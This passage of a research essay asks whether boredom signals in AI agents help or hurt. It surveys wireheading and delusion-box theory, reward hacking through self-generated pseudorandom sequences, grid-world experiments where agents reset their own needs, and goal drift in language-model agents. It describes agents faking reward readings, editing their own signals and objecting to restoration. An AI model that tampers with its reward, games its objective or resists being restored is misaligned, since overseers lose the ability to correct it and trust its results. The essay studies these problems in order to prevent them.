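*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that gives agents more control. Each agent can rewrite the part of its program that proposes edits, as well as the part that does tasks. Exploration mattered here too. Over five runs of each version, removing the archive reduced the median score from 0.710 to 0 for predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and from 0.372 to 0.116 for designing rewards for a robot.

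In the main experiments, the outer loop still chose the parents. It gave each agent a weight based on its performance, s, and the number of working offspring it already had, n:

weight = s × 1/(1 + n)

If the best three agents have an average score of 0.5, an agent that scores 0.5 has an s of 0.5, and one that scores 0.4 has an s of about 0.27. Once the better agent has produced one working offspring, its weight falls to 0.25, and the loop is slightly more likely to pick the worse agent if that agent has none. This is a little like boredom, except that the weight falls even if the offspring are excellent.

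The agents did make changes of their own that affected exploration. One wrote a performance tracker that compares the average score of the last five agents with that of the five before, a simple measure of the kind of progress a boredom signal has to track. Another, without being told to, planned fundamental changes when more than five rounds remained and cautious ones when two or fewer remained. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument for replacing boredom with calculation.

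In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the most recent agent rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which was random at first. In all five runs, the agents soon replaced random choice with versions of the Upper Confidence Bound, a rule that favours options the agent has rarely tried. In several runs, they also added a stagnation detector, which multiplied the weight on exploration by 1.4 whenever the variance of the scores fell below 0.01.

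This detector comes close to a boredom signal that the agents built for themselves, but it wasn't very good. Scores of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 have a variance of about 0.003, so the detector would treat this steady improvement as stagnation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the agents' selection rules had become too complicated and sensitive. The median test score was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 when agents could edit the rule, and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

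The result is evidence that capable agents will keep some way of exploring, but weaker evidence that they would keep a boredom signal they already had. The agents started with too much exploration, since random selection gives an unpromising agent the same chance as a promising one. They reduced it and added a calculated bonus, which looks more like replacing a crude drive than preserving one. The Upper Confidence Bound, a standard textbook method, was also very probably in the underlying language model's training data, so the model may have used it by default.

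The agents also could not change how the system scored them. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, they could edit parts of the policy but had no access to the goal.

Newer systems also mostly leave exploration to the outer loop, so they keep exploring mainly because their designers require it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of all an agent's descendants, so it can return to a mediocre agent whose descendants are promising. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes a system that builds on *Hyperagents* and keeps the fixed rule for selecting parents used there.

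### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether agents would keep a boredom signal, researchers would have to start with agents that have a useful one and let them delete it. The outer loop should not explore itself, so each agent would replace its predecessor. The signal could be a counter in the agent's code that rises while the agent's results fail to improve. When the counter reaches a threshold, the agent would abandon its current approach.

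A second group of agents should have a decoy, a piece of code of about the same length that counts something irrelevant and has no effect. Agents may delete code just to tidy up, and the rate at which they delete the decoy would show how often that happens. Some agents in each group should work on short tasks, where the signal mostly wastes time, and others on long tasks with dead ends, where it helps. Researchers would also need copies that can't edit the signal, to measure what the others gain or lose by deleting it.

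Who decides which edits to keep also matters. In one version of the experiment, the agent would accept or reject each edit after considering its effects. In another, the system would automatically keep any edit that raised the score on a quick test. If the signal disappeared only in the automatic version, the cause would be the test rather than the agent's own judgement.

Agents that delete the signal on short tasks and keep it on long ones are probably treating it as a tool. If they delete it about as often as they delete the decoy on both kinds of task, they probably don't understand what it does, much like the ignorant agent. Agents that keep it on short tasks, even after seeing that it lowers their score, might value variety for its own sake or might just be reluctant to change their code. To separate these explanations, researchers could offer them an edit that removes the signal but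 keeps their activities just as varied. Agents that value only the variety should not object to this edit.

The experiment would need many more than five runs, since five weren't enough to distinguish a score of 0.428 from one of 0.532. Each run would also have to last long enough for a mistaken deletion to do harm, because an agent that deletes its boredom signal in the tenth round may not reach a dead end until the two-hundredth.

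## Does boredom protect an agent from wireheading?

A lever that sets an agent's reward reading to the maximum produces the same input at every press, so an agent that tires of constant input should eventually stop pressing it. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, makes nearly the same argument about agents in a dark room, which leave once they can predict everything in it because they no longer earn reward for learning.

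But his agents can also get ordinary reward for a task, and the simplest method he suggests is to add this to the learning reward. Suppose the lever gives a reward of 1 per step and teaches the agent nothing, while the task gives 0.65 plus 0.2 for what the agent learns. The totals are 1 and 0.85, so the agent stays at the lever. If boredom is only the absence of a learning reward, a large enough reward from elsewhere will outweigh it.

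A penalty that grows with repetition works better. Suppose each press makes the next one worth 0.1 less, each step away from the lever restores 0.1, work gives 0.65, and the agent always takes whichever option gives more at that moment. The first four presses give 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A fifth would give only 0.6, so the agent works for one step. That brings the next press back to 0.7, and from then on the agent alternates between working and pressing. Boredom roughly halves the wireheading but doesn't end it, because it fades whenever the agent leaves the lever.

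The obvious objection to the hopeful argument is that an agent that can change its reward reading can probably change its boredom signal too. The alternating agent averages 0.675 per step and would get 1 with its boredom switched off, so the edit would gain it 0.325 per step. A hedonistic agent would make the edit because it scores the future by the utility function it will have then. A realistic agent scores the future by its present utility function. If its goals concern the world, it wouldn't make the edit, but it wouldn't want the lever either. Boredom is therefore most useful to an agent that wants a high reading and can't easily edit its boredom.

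### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) generalizes the lever to a "delusion box" placed between the agent and the world. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box, which can change anything the agent is about to observe. The box initially changes nothing. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) describes the box as a precise analogue of the 1954 experiment behind the word "wireheading", in which a rat pushed a bar to send current into its brain's reward centre.

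Ring and Orseau give the box to four agents. All have unlimited computing power, like AIXI, and differ mainly in what they try to maximise.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximises its reward reading, which lies between 0 and 1, so it programs the box to show 1. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If P is the probability that it does, trying to use the box is worth at least P per step. Suppose honest behaviour gives an average reward of r in a world with a box. Even if honest behaviour gave the full reward of 1 in every world without one, it would be worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

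P > 1/(2 − r)

With r at 0.5, it does so once it is more than two-thirds sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets a single reward of 1 when it observes that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the reward's value. Suppose reaching the real goal takes ten steps and the box can fake the observation in one. The box is then worth trying if P is above 2<sup>1−10</sup>, or about 0.2%.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a point for each correct prediction. It programs the box to show something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, which has the same effect as staying in a dark room.

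Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some future date. Its utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the worlds that fit its history h. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, and all of them contain the box. If the agent programs the box to show zeros, it will see zeros in every one of these worlds, so it rules out none and ρ stays at 1. If it leaves the box alone, and each observation rules out half of the remaining worlds, ρ falls to 1/16 after four observations. More elaborate fakes don't help. The agent wrote the program and has unlimited computing power, so it already knows what the program will show.

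Ring and Orseau argue this informally and don't prove it, and their argument doesn't rule out occasional use of the box. But it shows that a drive to learn can protect an agent that has complete control over what it sees.

### How much this resembles boredom

Like a bored agent, the knowledge-seeker avoids constant input, but it doesn't have to get bored first because it can predict that it would learn nothing from the box. It can therefore also avoid a lever that it could never let go of, whereas an agent that relied on boredom would get bored only after grabbing the lever.

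The knowledge-seeker also doesn't tire of noise. In Ring and Orseau's model, every possible world is a deterministic program, and a stream of random digits is the output of a very long program. Each new digit rules out the worlds that predicted a different digit, so the agent keeps gaining the knowledge it seeks. It would easily fall into the noisy-television problem, which a boredom signal that tracked learning progress is supposed to avoid.

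More importantly, the knowledge-seeker has no other task, so the argument doesn't carry over to an agent that adds boredom or curiosity to an ordinary reward. Ring and Orseau point out that the reinforcement-learning agent can use the box and still observe the world, because it only has to change its reward reading. An agent that also wanted to learn could fix its reward at 1, leave the rest of its observations alone, and go exploring. Boredom would make this agent look for new things to explore, but wouldn't make it return to its task.

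Even then, the agent might have a reason to remove its boredom. Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a fixed maximum reward has little to lose except the code that collects the reward. Under some simplifying assumptions, the optimal version of this agent behaves exactly like one that only wants to survive. It explores as far as this helps it foresee danger, but in some worlds it stops exploring permanently because it suspects that an untried action would erase its code. A boredom signal that kept pushing it towards untried actions would put that code at risk.

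Hibbard recommends a protection that doesn't involve boredom. The agent's utility function scores the state of the world, as the agent's model describes it, instead of scoring its observations. If that model includes the box, the agent knows that a faked observation changes nothing it cares about. Hibbard compares this with his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He values his health and family now, and he expects that addiction would make him stop valuing them.

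This works only if the agent's model is accurate. Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is fair for large errors, but a small error about which readings to trust might cause wireheading and few other problems. A boredom signal could then be a useful backup, if it made the agent stop attending to a reading that never changed.

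### Novelty made to order

An agent rewarded for learning can also manufacture things to learn. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) argues that data are interesting as long as an observer keeps finding ways to compress them into shorter descriptions from which it can recover the data exactly. The intrinsic reward is the number of bits saved. Newton's law of gravity, for example, gives a large reward because one short formula can replace much of a long record of falling apples.

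When Schmidhuber presented this theory at a conference in 2009, Yudkowsky objected from the audience that an agent could get far more reward from a device that encrypted a regular stream of ones and zeros and then revealed the key. The earliest printed version of the objection seems to be in Looks (2010), *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, which credits it to Steve Rayhawk.

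Rayhawk's version uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. A 20-bit seed can produce a sequence of 2<sup>20</sup> bits, or about a million. An agent that doesn't know the seed finds no pattern and has to store the whole sequence. It then looks up the seed, after which it needs to store only those 20 bits and the generator's code. The agent has saved almost a million bits without learning anything useful, and it can repeat this with a new seed.

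Even if a limited agent recognises that a sequence came from its own generator, it still can't compress the sequence without the seed, so knowing the trick doesn't stop the reward. Most people would probably tire of this game after a few rounds, so human boredom seems to respond to something other than bits saved, perhaps to whether an insight is of a new kind.

Looks shows that the objection depends on how the agent accounts for computation. If the agent counts only the length of a description, and not its running time, it can describe the sequence as "try every seed until the output starts with these bits" and store only the first few dozen bits. This description is almost as short as the seed, so learning the seed saves almost nothing. If the agent also counts the logarithm of the running time, trying every seed takes about 24 bits and knowing the seed about 20, so the reward for learning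 the seed is only about 4 bits.

However, both calculations assume that the agent can try every seed, whereas Schmidhuber's theory is about learners with limited computing power. Such an agent could use a 128-bit seed, which no computer could find by trial and error, to produce a million-bit sequence, and it would get the full reward every time.

Schmidhuber doesn't seem to have answered the objection directly. He thanks Looks for comments in his 2010 overview, which includes a measure under which halving the running time counts as much as saving one bit. That resembles Looks's second calculation and has the same limitation. Schmidhuber also wants agents to invent number sequences that obey unknown mathematical laws, since that amounts to mathematical discovery. This seems right, but it means that designers can't solve the problem by withholding reward for every pattern the agent made itself.

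Another possible solution is to count the arrival of the sequence as a loss. Schmidhuber's reward compares the agent's old and new compression methods on the same data, so it ignores the million bits the sequence adds and counts only the bits the seed removes. If the reward counted both, each round would leave the agent about 20 bits worse off. But every other new observation would also count as a loss until the agent learned to compress it, so the agent might prefer a dark room after all.

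Looks suggests giving different kinds of data different weights, so that compressing books or pictures of faces earns a reward and compressing coded sequences earns none. This is less elegant, but some form of it is probably necessary. It requires designers to decide what is worth learning. Designers could also measure the agent's progress on observations it didn't choose, which would make it harder to earn reward from sequences it produced itself.

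In all these cases the agent's reading is accurate, because it has improved its compression. This makes the trick closer to exploiting a badly designed reward than to wireheading. But a boredom signal based on the same measure wouldn't help, because each new seed would lower the signal again.

A self-modifying agent might get reward without a generator, by erasing something it knows and learning it again. This achieves nothing if the reward counts losses as well as gains, because forgetting a rule that saves 1,000 bits subtracts 1,000 from the reward and relearning it adds 1,000 back. If the reward counts only gains, the agent can earn the same 1,000 as often as it likes.

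### A capped reward that agents could reset

Metoyer tested a reward in which gains and losses do cancel. It is the fall in the drive D, the sum of the squares of the agent's needs to see new views, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each need grows by a small amount g at every step:

new need = old need + g − relief

The relief is 0.1 for a new view and 1 for grasping an object or opening a door. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

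(D<sub>0</sub> − D<sub>1</sub>) + (D<sub>1</sub> − D<sub>2</sub>) + … + (D<sub>T−1</sub> − D<sub>T</sub>) = D<sub>0</sub> − D<sub>T</sub>

Everything between the first and last terms cancels. D starts at 0.75 and can't fall below 0, so the agent can never get more than 0.75 in total. Metoyer proves that the cap also holds when later rewards count for less.

Resetting all three needs to zero doesn't get around the cap. With g at 1/160, each need grows to 0.0625 in the ten steps after a reset. This raises D to about 0.012, so the agent loses 0.012, and a second reset only recovers that loss.

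Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on two small grid puzzles, DoorKey and KeyCorridor. In both, the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. It then has to reach a goal in DoorKey or pick up a ball in KeyCorridor. The task reward for succeeding is close to 1 if the agent is quick. Each training run used a different random seed, and Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time, on average, in the last tenth of training.

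When agents could reset their needs, 2 of 80 runs solved the task in DoorKey and 0 of 20 did in KeyCorridor. When they couldn't, 71 of 80 runs solved it in DoorKey and all 20 did in KeyCorridor.

### The learner failed, not the reward

The agents would have received more reward by solving the task. An agent that didn't solve it could get at most 0.75. Metoyer sampled 200 layouts of each puzzle, and on every layout the best route that used the reset and also solved the task earned at least 1.46. The best policy is therefore to press the reset once or twice and still solve the task. Metoyer made this check only after the experiments, and for agents that can see the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a small part of it.

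Ring and Orseau argue that three of the agents use the box because doing so is the best way to achieve their objectives. Metoyer's agents, by contrast, did badly even by their own reward. A perfect planner with the same needs and reset action would have solved the puzzles.

The agents' choices in DoorKey were still close to random at the end of training, so it would also be misleading to say that they learned to wirehead. They pressed the reset on between 6% and 27% of steps, depending on the settings, while an agent choosing completely at random among its seven actions would press it on 14%. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about 15%. In all but one of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once by accident, but in most runs it never learned to do so reliably.

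Metoyer suggests an explanation but didn't test it. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about every seven steps, which keeps its needs low and earns it almost all of the 0.75. It can learn little more from this reward than when to press. The frequent small rewards from pressing may also mask the rare reward for reaching the goal.

If this is right, easy relief can make a useful signal harmful. In one DoorKey setting, agents with no needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Agents with needs solved it in all 20, but when they could also reset those needs without effort, they solved it in only 1, fewer than the agents with no needs.

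### Putting a price on the reset

In the same setting, Metoyer then subtracted a fixed cost from the agent's reward each time it pressed the reset:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | – |

With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing the reset, agents solved the task again in every run, although they learned more slowly than agents without the reset. The first press still relieves 0.75 of boredom, but an agent that solves the task gets much of this relief anyway when it picks up the key and opens the door. For a simplified version of the puzzle without the need for new views, Metoyer calculated that the reset adds only about 0.012 to the value of the best policy, so pressing it is a mistake at any higher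 penalty.

The result surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that only 3 of the 20 runs would solve the task at a cost of 0.1. It is encouraging for designers, who may not have to make tampering impossible. But Metoyer tried the costs on only one of the two puzzles. The agents also could not change the cost, whereas a self-modifying agent might be able to edit it along with its needs.

### How much of this was boredom

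Only the need for new views resembles boredom, and it did little by itself. Metoyer compared agents that had only this need with agents that got a standard novelty bonus, which shrinks as the agent sees the same view more often. With the bonus, 17 of 20 runs solved DoorKey. With only the need for new views, 11 runs solved it when the need grew slowly, and none did when it grew four times as fast. The bonus also did better on average in a larger version of the puzzle.

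One possible reason is that the agent's need is easily satisfied, which leaves it little incentive to keep looking for the key. Under the formula, five new views in quick succession bring the need from 0.5 to about zero. Another view then brings almost no reward until the need has grown again, which takes 16 steps per 0.1 even at the faster rate.

Letting the needs grow back didn't seem to help either. Metoyer had expected this to speed up learning, but agents whose needs never grew back learned at least as quickly. Most of the benefit of the full reward came from the bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door, which Metoyer had built in by hand.

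In some DoorKey runs without the reset, agents got stuck despite a strong need for new views. When the needs grew by 1/20 per step, 9 of 10 runs ended with the agent picking up and dropping the key over and over. This kept the need to grasp low, while the need for new views averaged between 0.90 and 0.96 out of 1. A flaw in how Metoyer replayed these agents may have affected the averages, but they still suggest that a strong boredom signal can fail to change an agent's behavior if it has learned to relieve some other need instead. These agents were also losing reward overall, so this was another failure of learning. This failure didn't occur in KeyCorridor, where some agents repeatedly picked up the key early in training but almost all stopped.

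Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses turned out to be wrong. These included a formula for when agents would get stuck picking up the key, and the idea that they get stuck because they haven't yet found the goal. Metoyer reports all nine, which makes the main result more credible, but the errors also show how hard it is to predict what a learner will do from its reward alone. Both puzzles were small, and every agent learned with PPO under nearly the same settings. A version of PPO that discouraged random behaviour more strongly might have coped with the reset.

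### When boredom could help, and how to find out

Boredom could reduce wireheading if the agent can't easily silence it, if it responds to what the agent learns about the world rather than to coded sequences or memories the agent has erased, and if it is strong enough to outweigh the reward from wireheading. Even then, boredom would only push the agent away from wireheading, and the agent would still need a reason to go back to its task.

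Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Metoyer's reset cleared all three needs at once and left the task reward alone, so the experiments can't show whether boredom would have driven an agent away from a lever that faked the task reward. A better experiment would let agents edit the two signals separately. One action would set the task reward to its maximum for a step, and another would set the boredom signal to zero. Researchers would need at least four groups:

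| Group | Has a boredom signal | Can fake the task reward | Can reset its boredom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If boredom protects against wireheading, the third group should spend less time faking its reward than the first, and more time on the task. The second group would show how well the agents do without a lever. The fourth would test the obvious objection to the hopeful argument, and researchers could vary how much an agent must give up to reset its boredom. They should also calculate the best possible policy for each group, because Metoyer's agents failed at a task that a better learner would have solved.

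A perfect planner in the fourth group would fake its reward and reset its boredom whenever the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. An ordinary learner might not, because resetting its boredom is most useful once it has learned to fake its reward and begun to tire of doing so. If agents rarely discovered that they could do both, boredom might protect ordinary learners from wireheading, though not perfect planners.

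## Can an agent get bored without losing its goals?

A bored agent might change its methods or tasks, which can help it reach its goal, or it might give up the goal itself. An agent that people rely on for a particular purpose therefore needs a boredom signal that gets it out of dead ends without making it abandon that purpose.

### Methods, tasks and goals

Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a town's drinking water safe. Its current task is to find where bacteria are getting in, and its method is to test one well after another. After forty wells it has found nothing.

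Suppose an agent is trying to make water safe and has been testing wells for the source of bacteria without success. If it gets bored with the method, it might test the pipes between the wells instead. If it gets bored with the task, it might leave the search for a while and replace old filters, which also makes the water safer. If it gets bored with the goal, it might start composing music and let the bacteria spread. The same run of useless results could cause any of these changes.

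*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) describes human thought as a hierarchy of programs that call one another. A program for walking to an address calls a program for walking one block, which calls programs for single steps. A program can end because it has reached its goal or come close enough. It can also end through impatience, when it has used up its time, or discouragement, when a set of approaches has failed. Control then returns to the program one level up.

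Boredom could work like impatience, returning an agent from a task to the larger one it serves. An agent bored with testing wells would go back to asking how to find the bacteria, and if it got bored with that search, it would go back to asking how to make the water safe. Making the water safe is its goal and serves no larger task, so a designer could give the agent no way to abandon it out of boredom.

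People need to be able to drop a goal because, as Simon points out, a living thing has many needs and must be able to stop pursuing one before that one takes all its attention. According to Bench and Lench, boredom doesn't push people towards any particular new goal, but this does little harm because someone who loses interest in one goal still has others. Elpidorou, in *The bored mind is a guiding mind*, even argues that boredom helps people return to activities that fit their overall projects. But the water agent has only one overall project, so if it gets bored with that, it has nothing to return to.

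In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque describe a committed agent as one that keeps its goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. Such an agent cannot drop a goal out of boredom. This rule suits an agent's top-level goals but not its methods. An agent with a faulty test kit could keep testing wells forever, because it might never become certain that the tests will fail. So the agent needs commitment to its top-level goals and something like boredom with its methods.

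### Boredom in the middle

Yudkowsky similarly proposes that minds in general should seek novelty at a middle level and accept repetition above and below it. The lowest level consists of things so simple that nobody could avoid repeating them, such as breathing or, for a computer, switching transistors. The highest consists of things that stay the same but leave room for an immense variety of thoughts and actions, such as updating beliefs on evidence and caring about sentient minds. A physicist who got bored with updating on evidence and started forming beliefs some other way would stop discovering anything.

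To show how boredom could reach the wrong level, he imagines a conscious chess program that can't see how it works. It never gets bored, because every game brings new opponents and positions. Then it gains access to its own code and can watch the code run. In every game, it evaluates positions with the same routine, sorts the possible moves with the same algorithm, looks one move further along the best line, and starts again. All its games now seem like the same activity.

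Yudkowsky has a small fear, which he calls unreasonable, that fully understanding intelligence would force him to choose between endless boredom and deleting what he knew. He doesn't expect this, because he already knows roughly how belief updating works and still enjoys learning. A mind that can edit itself could also exempt its basic algorithms from boredom, or stop noticing them. One reader similarly doubted that a musician who had spent a lifetime analyzing a piece by Bach would lose interest in it.

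When the program reads its code, it compares the same chess games at a different level of detail. At some level, almost any two activities are the same. Testing a well and composing a fugue, for example, are both computation. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore works only if something fixes the level at which the agent looks for repetition.

### Who draws the levels

Yudkowsky gives examples of the levels but no precise rule for finding them. A reader suggested that people don't get bored with breathing, or with jumping in a video game, because these are only means to an end. But methods are also only means to an end, and boredom with methods is probably the most useful kind. The reader also suggested that people get bored only with conscious activities. That rule might work for people, but it is hard to apply to an agent that can inspect everything it does.

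The level of an activity also depends on whose purposes we start from. For the town council, safe water is one way to keep people healthy, and the council could reasonably move money from water to vaccination if that saved more lives. If the agent set its levels from the council's point of view, safe water would be a middle-level goal, and the agent would be free to get bored with it. The designers have to decide which goal is this agent's top goal, and they can't determine that from how abstract or stable the goal is.

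An agent may also outgrow the levels its designers gave it. De Blanc (2011) explains in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent's goal can refer to things in its model of the world, and may stop making sense when the agent adopts a better model. For example, a goal defined by the movement of atoms is unclear in a quantum model that has no sharply defined atoms.

De Blanc tried a possible solution on a small example. An agent believes its corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five. De Blanc's program searched for a translation between the two models that let each predict the other as well as possible. In the best of ten runs, the translation matched the old right-hand end to the new one, so the agent kept its goal. But the middle position in the new corridor matched the second and third positions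 in the old one about equally.

If the designers had let the agent get bored in the second position but not in the third, the translation wouldn't settle whether it could get bored in the new middle position. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models, so the method is at best a partial answer for an agent with a realistic picture of the world.

An agent might also redraw the levels deliberately. If it experiences boredom as a penalty, it could reduce the penalty by putting well-testing on the same level as breathing, and then test wells forever. Or it could move its goal to the middle level and abandon it. An agent that judges edits by its current goals, as in the theorems of Everitt and colleagues, has a reason to avoid both. But it has to foresee the effects of the new labels, and it could mistake a change of goals for a harmless reorganisation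 of its categories.

It may be safer to restrict what the boredom signal can do than to rely on labels. In an explicit hierarchy like Simon's, boredom could make the agent drop a method or task but have no connection to the code that stores the goal. This is harder with a language-model agent, whose goal is often one piece of text among many. Its designers can make that text read-only, but they can't be sure how much weight the model will give it after a long run of dull tasks.

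### An agent that expects to get bored

If boredom does affect an agent's goals, the effect may be predictable. Suppose an agent can spend four months building a water tower. The finished tower is worth 10 to it, and an unfinished one is worth nothing. It could instead do odd jobs worth 2 per month. Today it prefers the tower, because four months of odd jobs would be worth only 8.

But suppose that once the agent starts the tower, boredom halves the value the agent places on it every month, while the odd jobs keep their value. After one month, the finished tower is worth only 5 to the agent and three months of odd jobs are worth 6, so the agent quits.

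*Who Are I* (2021) discusses three responses to conflicts of this kind, which the economist Robert Strotz distinguished in the 1950s. In this example they would work out as follows:

| What the agent does | Value by its original preferences |
|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee the change, starts the tower and quits | 6 |
| Foresees the change but can't bind itself, so it never starts | 8 |
| Binds itself to finish the tower | 10, minus the cost of binding |

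An agent that foresees its boredom should therefore give up as much as 2 to bind its later self.

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that an advanced AI's preferences could conflict over time because of how it discounts the future. In their example, an agent divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the number of days until the reward arrives. On Monday, it values 16 on Tuesday at 16/2 = 8 and 30 on Wednesday at 30/3 = 10, so it wants to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is available immediately and is worth 16, while the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

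If the agent could edit itself on Monday, it could make its later self keep counting the delay from Monday. On Tuesday it would still compare 8 with 10, and wait. Similarly, the builder could delete its boredom with the tower by fixing the tower's value at 10.

Miller and Yampolskiy also consider cruder ways to bind a later self, such as making it less intelligent or limiting its information so that it has to trust the old plan. That is dangerous if the plan is bad. They add that an agent might not want to edit a preference that is connected to others it values. This could easily be true of boredom, since the signal that would make the builder abandon the tower might also stop it from repeating a construction method that doesn't work. Ideally, the builder should bind itself against losing interest but still respond to new information, so that it stops if the ground turns out to be too soft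 for a tower.

*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that predictable changes in preference can also make an agent easy to exploit. Suppose an agent values a building permit at 10 today and will value it at 5 next month. A trader could sell the agent the permit for 9 today and buy it back for 6 next month, for a profit of 3. If the agent's interest recovered after a rest, the trader could repeat this. An agent that foresaw the whole sequence would refuse the first trade.

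A stable preference for varied histories creates no such conflict. Suppose the builder subtracts 0.5 from the value of its history for every month that repeats the previous month's work, instead of getting bored with the tower. The tower is then worth 10 − 3 × 0.5 = 8.5, and four different odd jobs are still worth 8, so the agent starts building. After a month, finishing still gives a total of 8.5 and quitting gives 6, so it continues. If it subtracted 1 per repetition instead, the tower would be worth 7 and the agent would never start. Either way, its later self agrees with the plan, because the agent already counted the repetition when it made the plan.

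A stable preference for variety can still compete with the agent's other goals. An agent that inspects a water supply and values variety highly might regularly skip dull inspections, even if its goals never changed. Its designers would need to make the preference weak enough that safe water always came first.

### Learning or corruption

In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, the philosopher Peter Suber (2002) distinguishes changes of desire that are a kind of learning, rather than a loss, from changes that the agent would originally have found harmful or despicable. A machine that looks for the secret of joy and decides that tranquillity is better is an example of the first kind, and a machine that tries to become less narcissistic but ends up willing to use violence for its own ends is an example of the second. Suber also imagines a machine that botches a cure for its migraines and starts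 causing them, although they hurt as much as before.

Suber thinks such accidents are likely because machines will probably be able to make precise edits to themselves long before they understand what those edits do. A machine might easily work out how to enlarge its memory, but it would have to experiment to make itself funnier, and he considers such experiments about as hazardous as trial and error in brain surgery. A misplaced semicolon could leave the machine unable to understand or undo the damage.

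The harder cases involve what Suber calls "desire surfing". A machine edits itself to satisfy one desire, and the edit gives it another as a side effect. It then edits itself to satisfy the new desire, and so on. It agrees to every step but may end up as something its earlier self would have abhorred. Boredom could keep this sequence going, since the machine might get bored with each new desire.

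Suber doesn't think this justifies stopping a competent machine for its own good. Many sane and worthy adults are happy to have become people their younger selves would have deplored. But his argument concerns machines that count as persons, and he allows people to intervene when a machine endangers others, for example when it is flying a plane. A town that depends on an agent for safe water has the same reason to keep the agent from losing interest.

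Suber gives examples but no general test for telling learning from corruption. One possible test is whether the earlier agent would approve of the change if it knew everything the later agent knows but wasn't bored. If the water agent stops testing wells because it has learned that the bacteria come from the pipes, the change passes. If it gives up water for music without having learned anything new about the value of either, the change fails. This test may be too strict for people, whose tastes can improve through experiences that are hard to reduce to information, but strictness is probably the safer error for an agent that is supposed to keep one purpose.

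An agent might also want to stay interested while feeling its interest fade. Suber compares this to an alcoholic who wants a drink but also wants to stop wanting one. A machine that knew which code to change could remove the craving without a long struggle, but it would do so only if its wish to stop was stronger than the craving. Otherwise, it might delete the wish. So an agent that wants to protect a goal from boredom should make the edit early, while its wish to keep the goal is still stronger than its boredom.

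An agent could also keep a back-up of itself or set its edits to expire. Suber points out that the edited machine may be happy as it is and object to being restored. The agent would have to authorise the restoration before making the edits and ensure that its later self couldn't block it.

### Restoring an agent's description

Restoring an agent's stated goals might not restore its behaviour. Tallam (2026) tested this in *Layered Mutability* with GPT-4.1 mini, replacing a description instructing the agent to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty with one instructing it to be concise and decisive. The agent then had a series of conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose which conversations to store in memory. Afterwards, Tallam restored the original description but left the memory unchanged.

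Another model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the edited traits, using five ambiguous tasks such as handling a suspicious payment:

| Description | Memory from the conversations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 2.0 |
| Edited | No | 7.0 |
| Edited | Yes | 7.0 |
| Restored | Yes | 5.4 |

The share of the change that remained was (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, or about two-thirds.

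This doesn't show that the edit itself had a lasting effect. The memory contained evidence that users liked quick, confident answers, so an agent whose description was never edited might also have become more decisive after reading that memory. Tallam didn't include a comparison group of such agents.

A follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the meaning of 240 responses without a model as a judge. After restoration, the average distance from the original agent's responses was still about 0.15, compared with 0.18 to 0.20 before. But the memory was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers that didn't depend on the agent's description, so the restored agents probably answered differently because of the extra text in their context. Tallam accepts that the follow-up can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from a general effect of changing the context.

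Records of past behaviour can affect an agent's goals in other ways. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it tested drifted further from their goals in long tasks that required them to adapt and put them under adversarial pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer agents, told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits, resisted such pressure well but often abandoned the goal when their context contained a record of weaker agents drifting from it. An agent that read notes it had written while bored with its goal might be at similar risk.

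### Agents that rewrite their own descriptions

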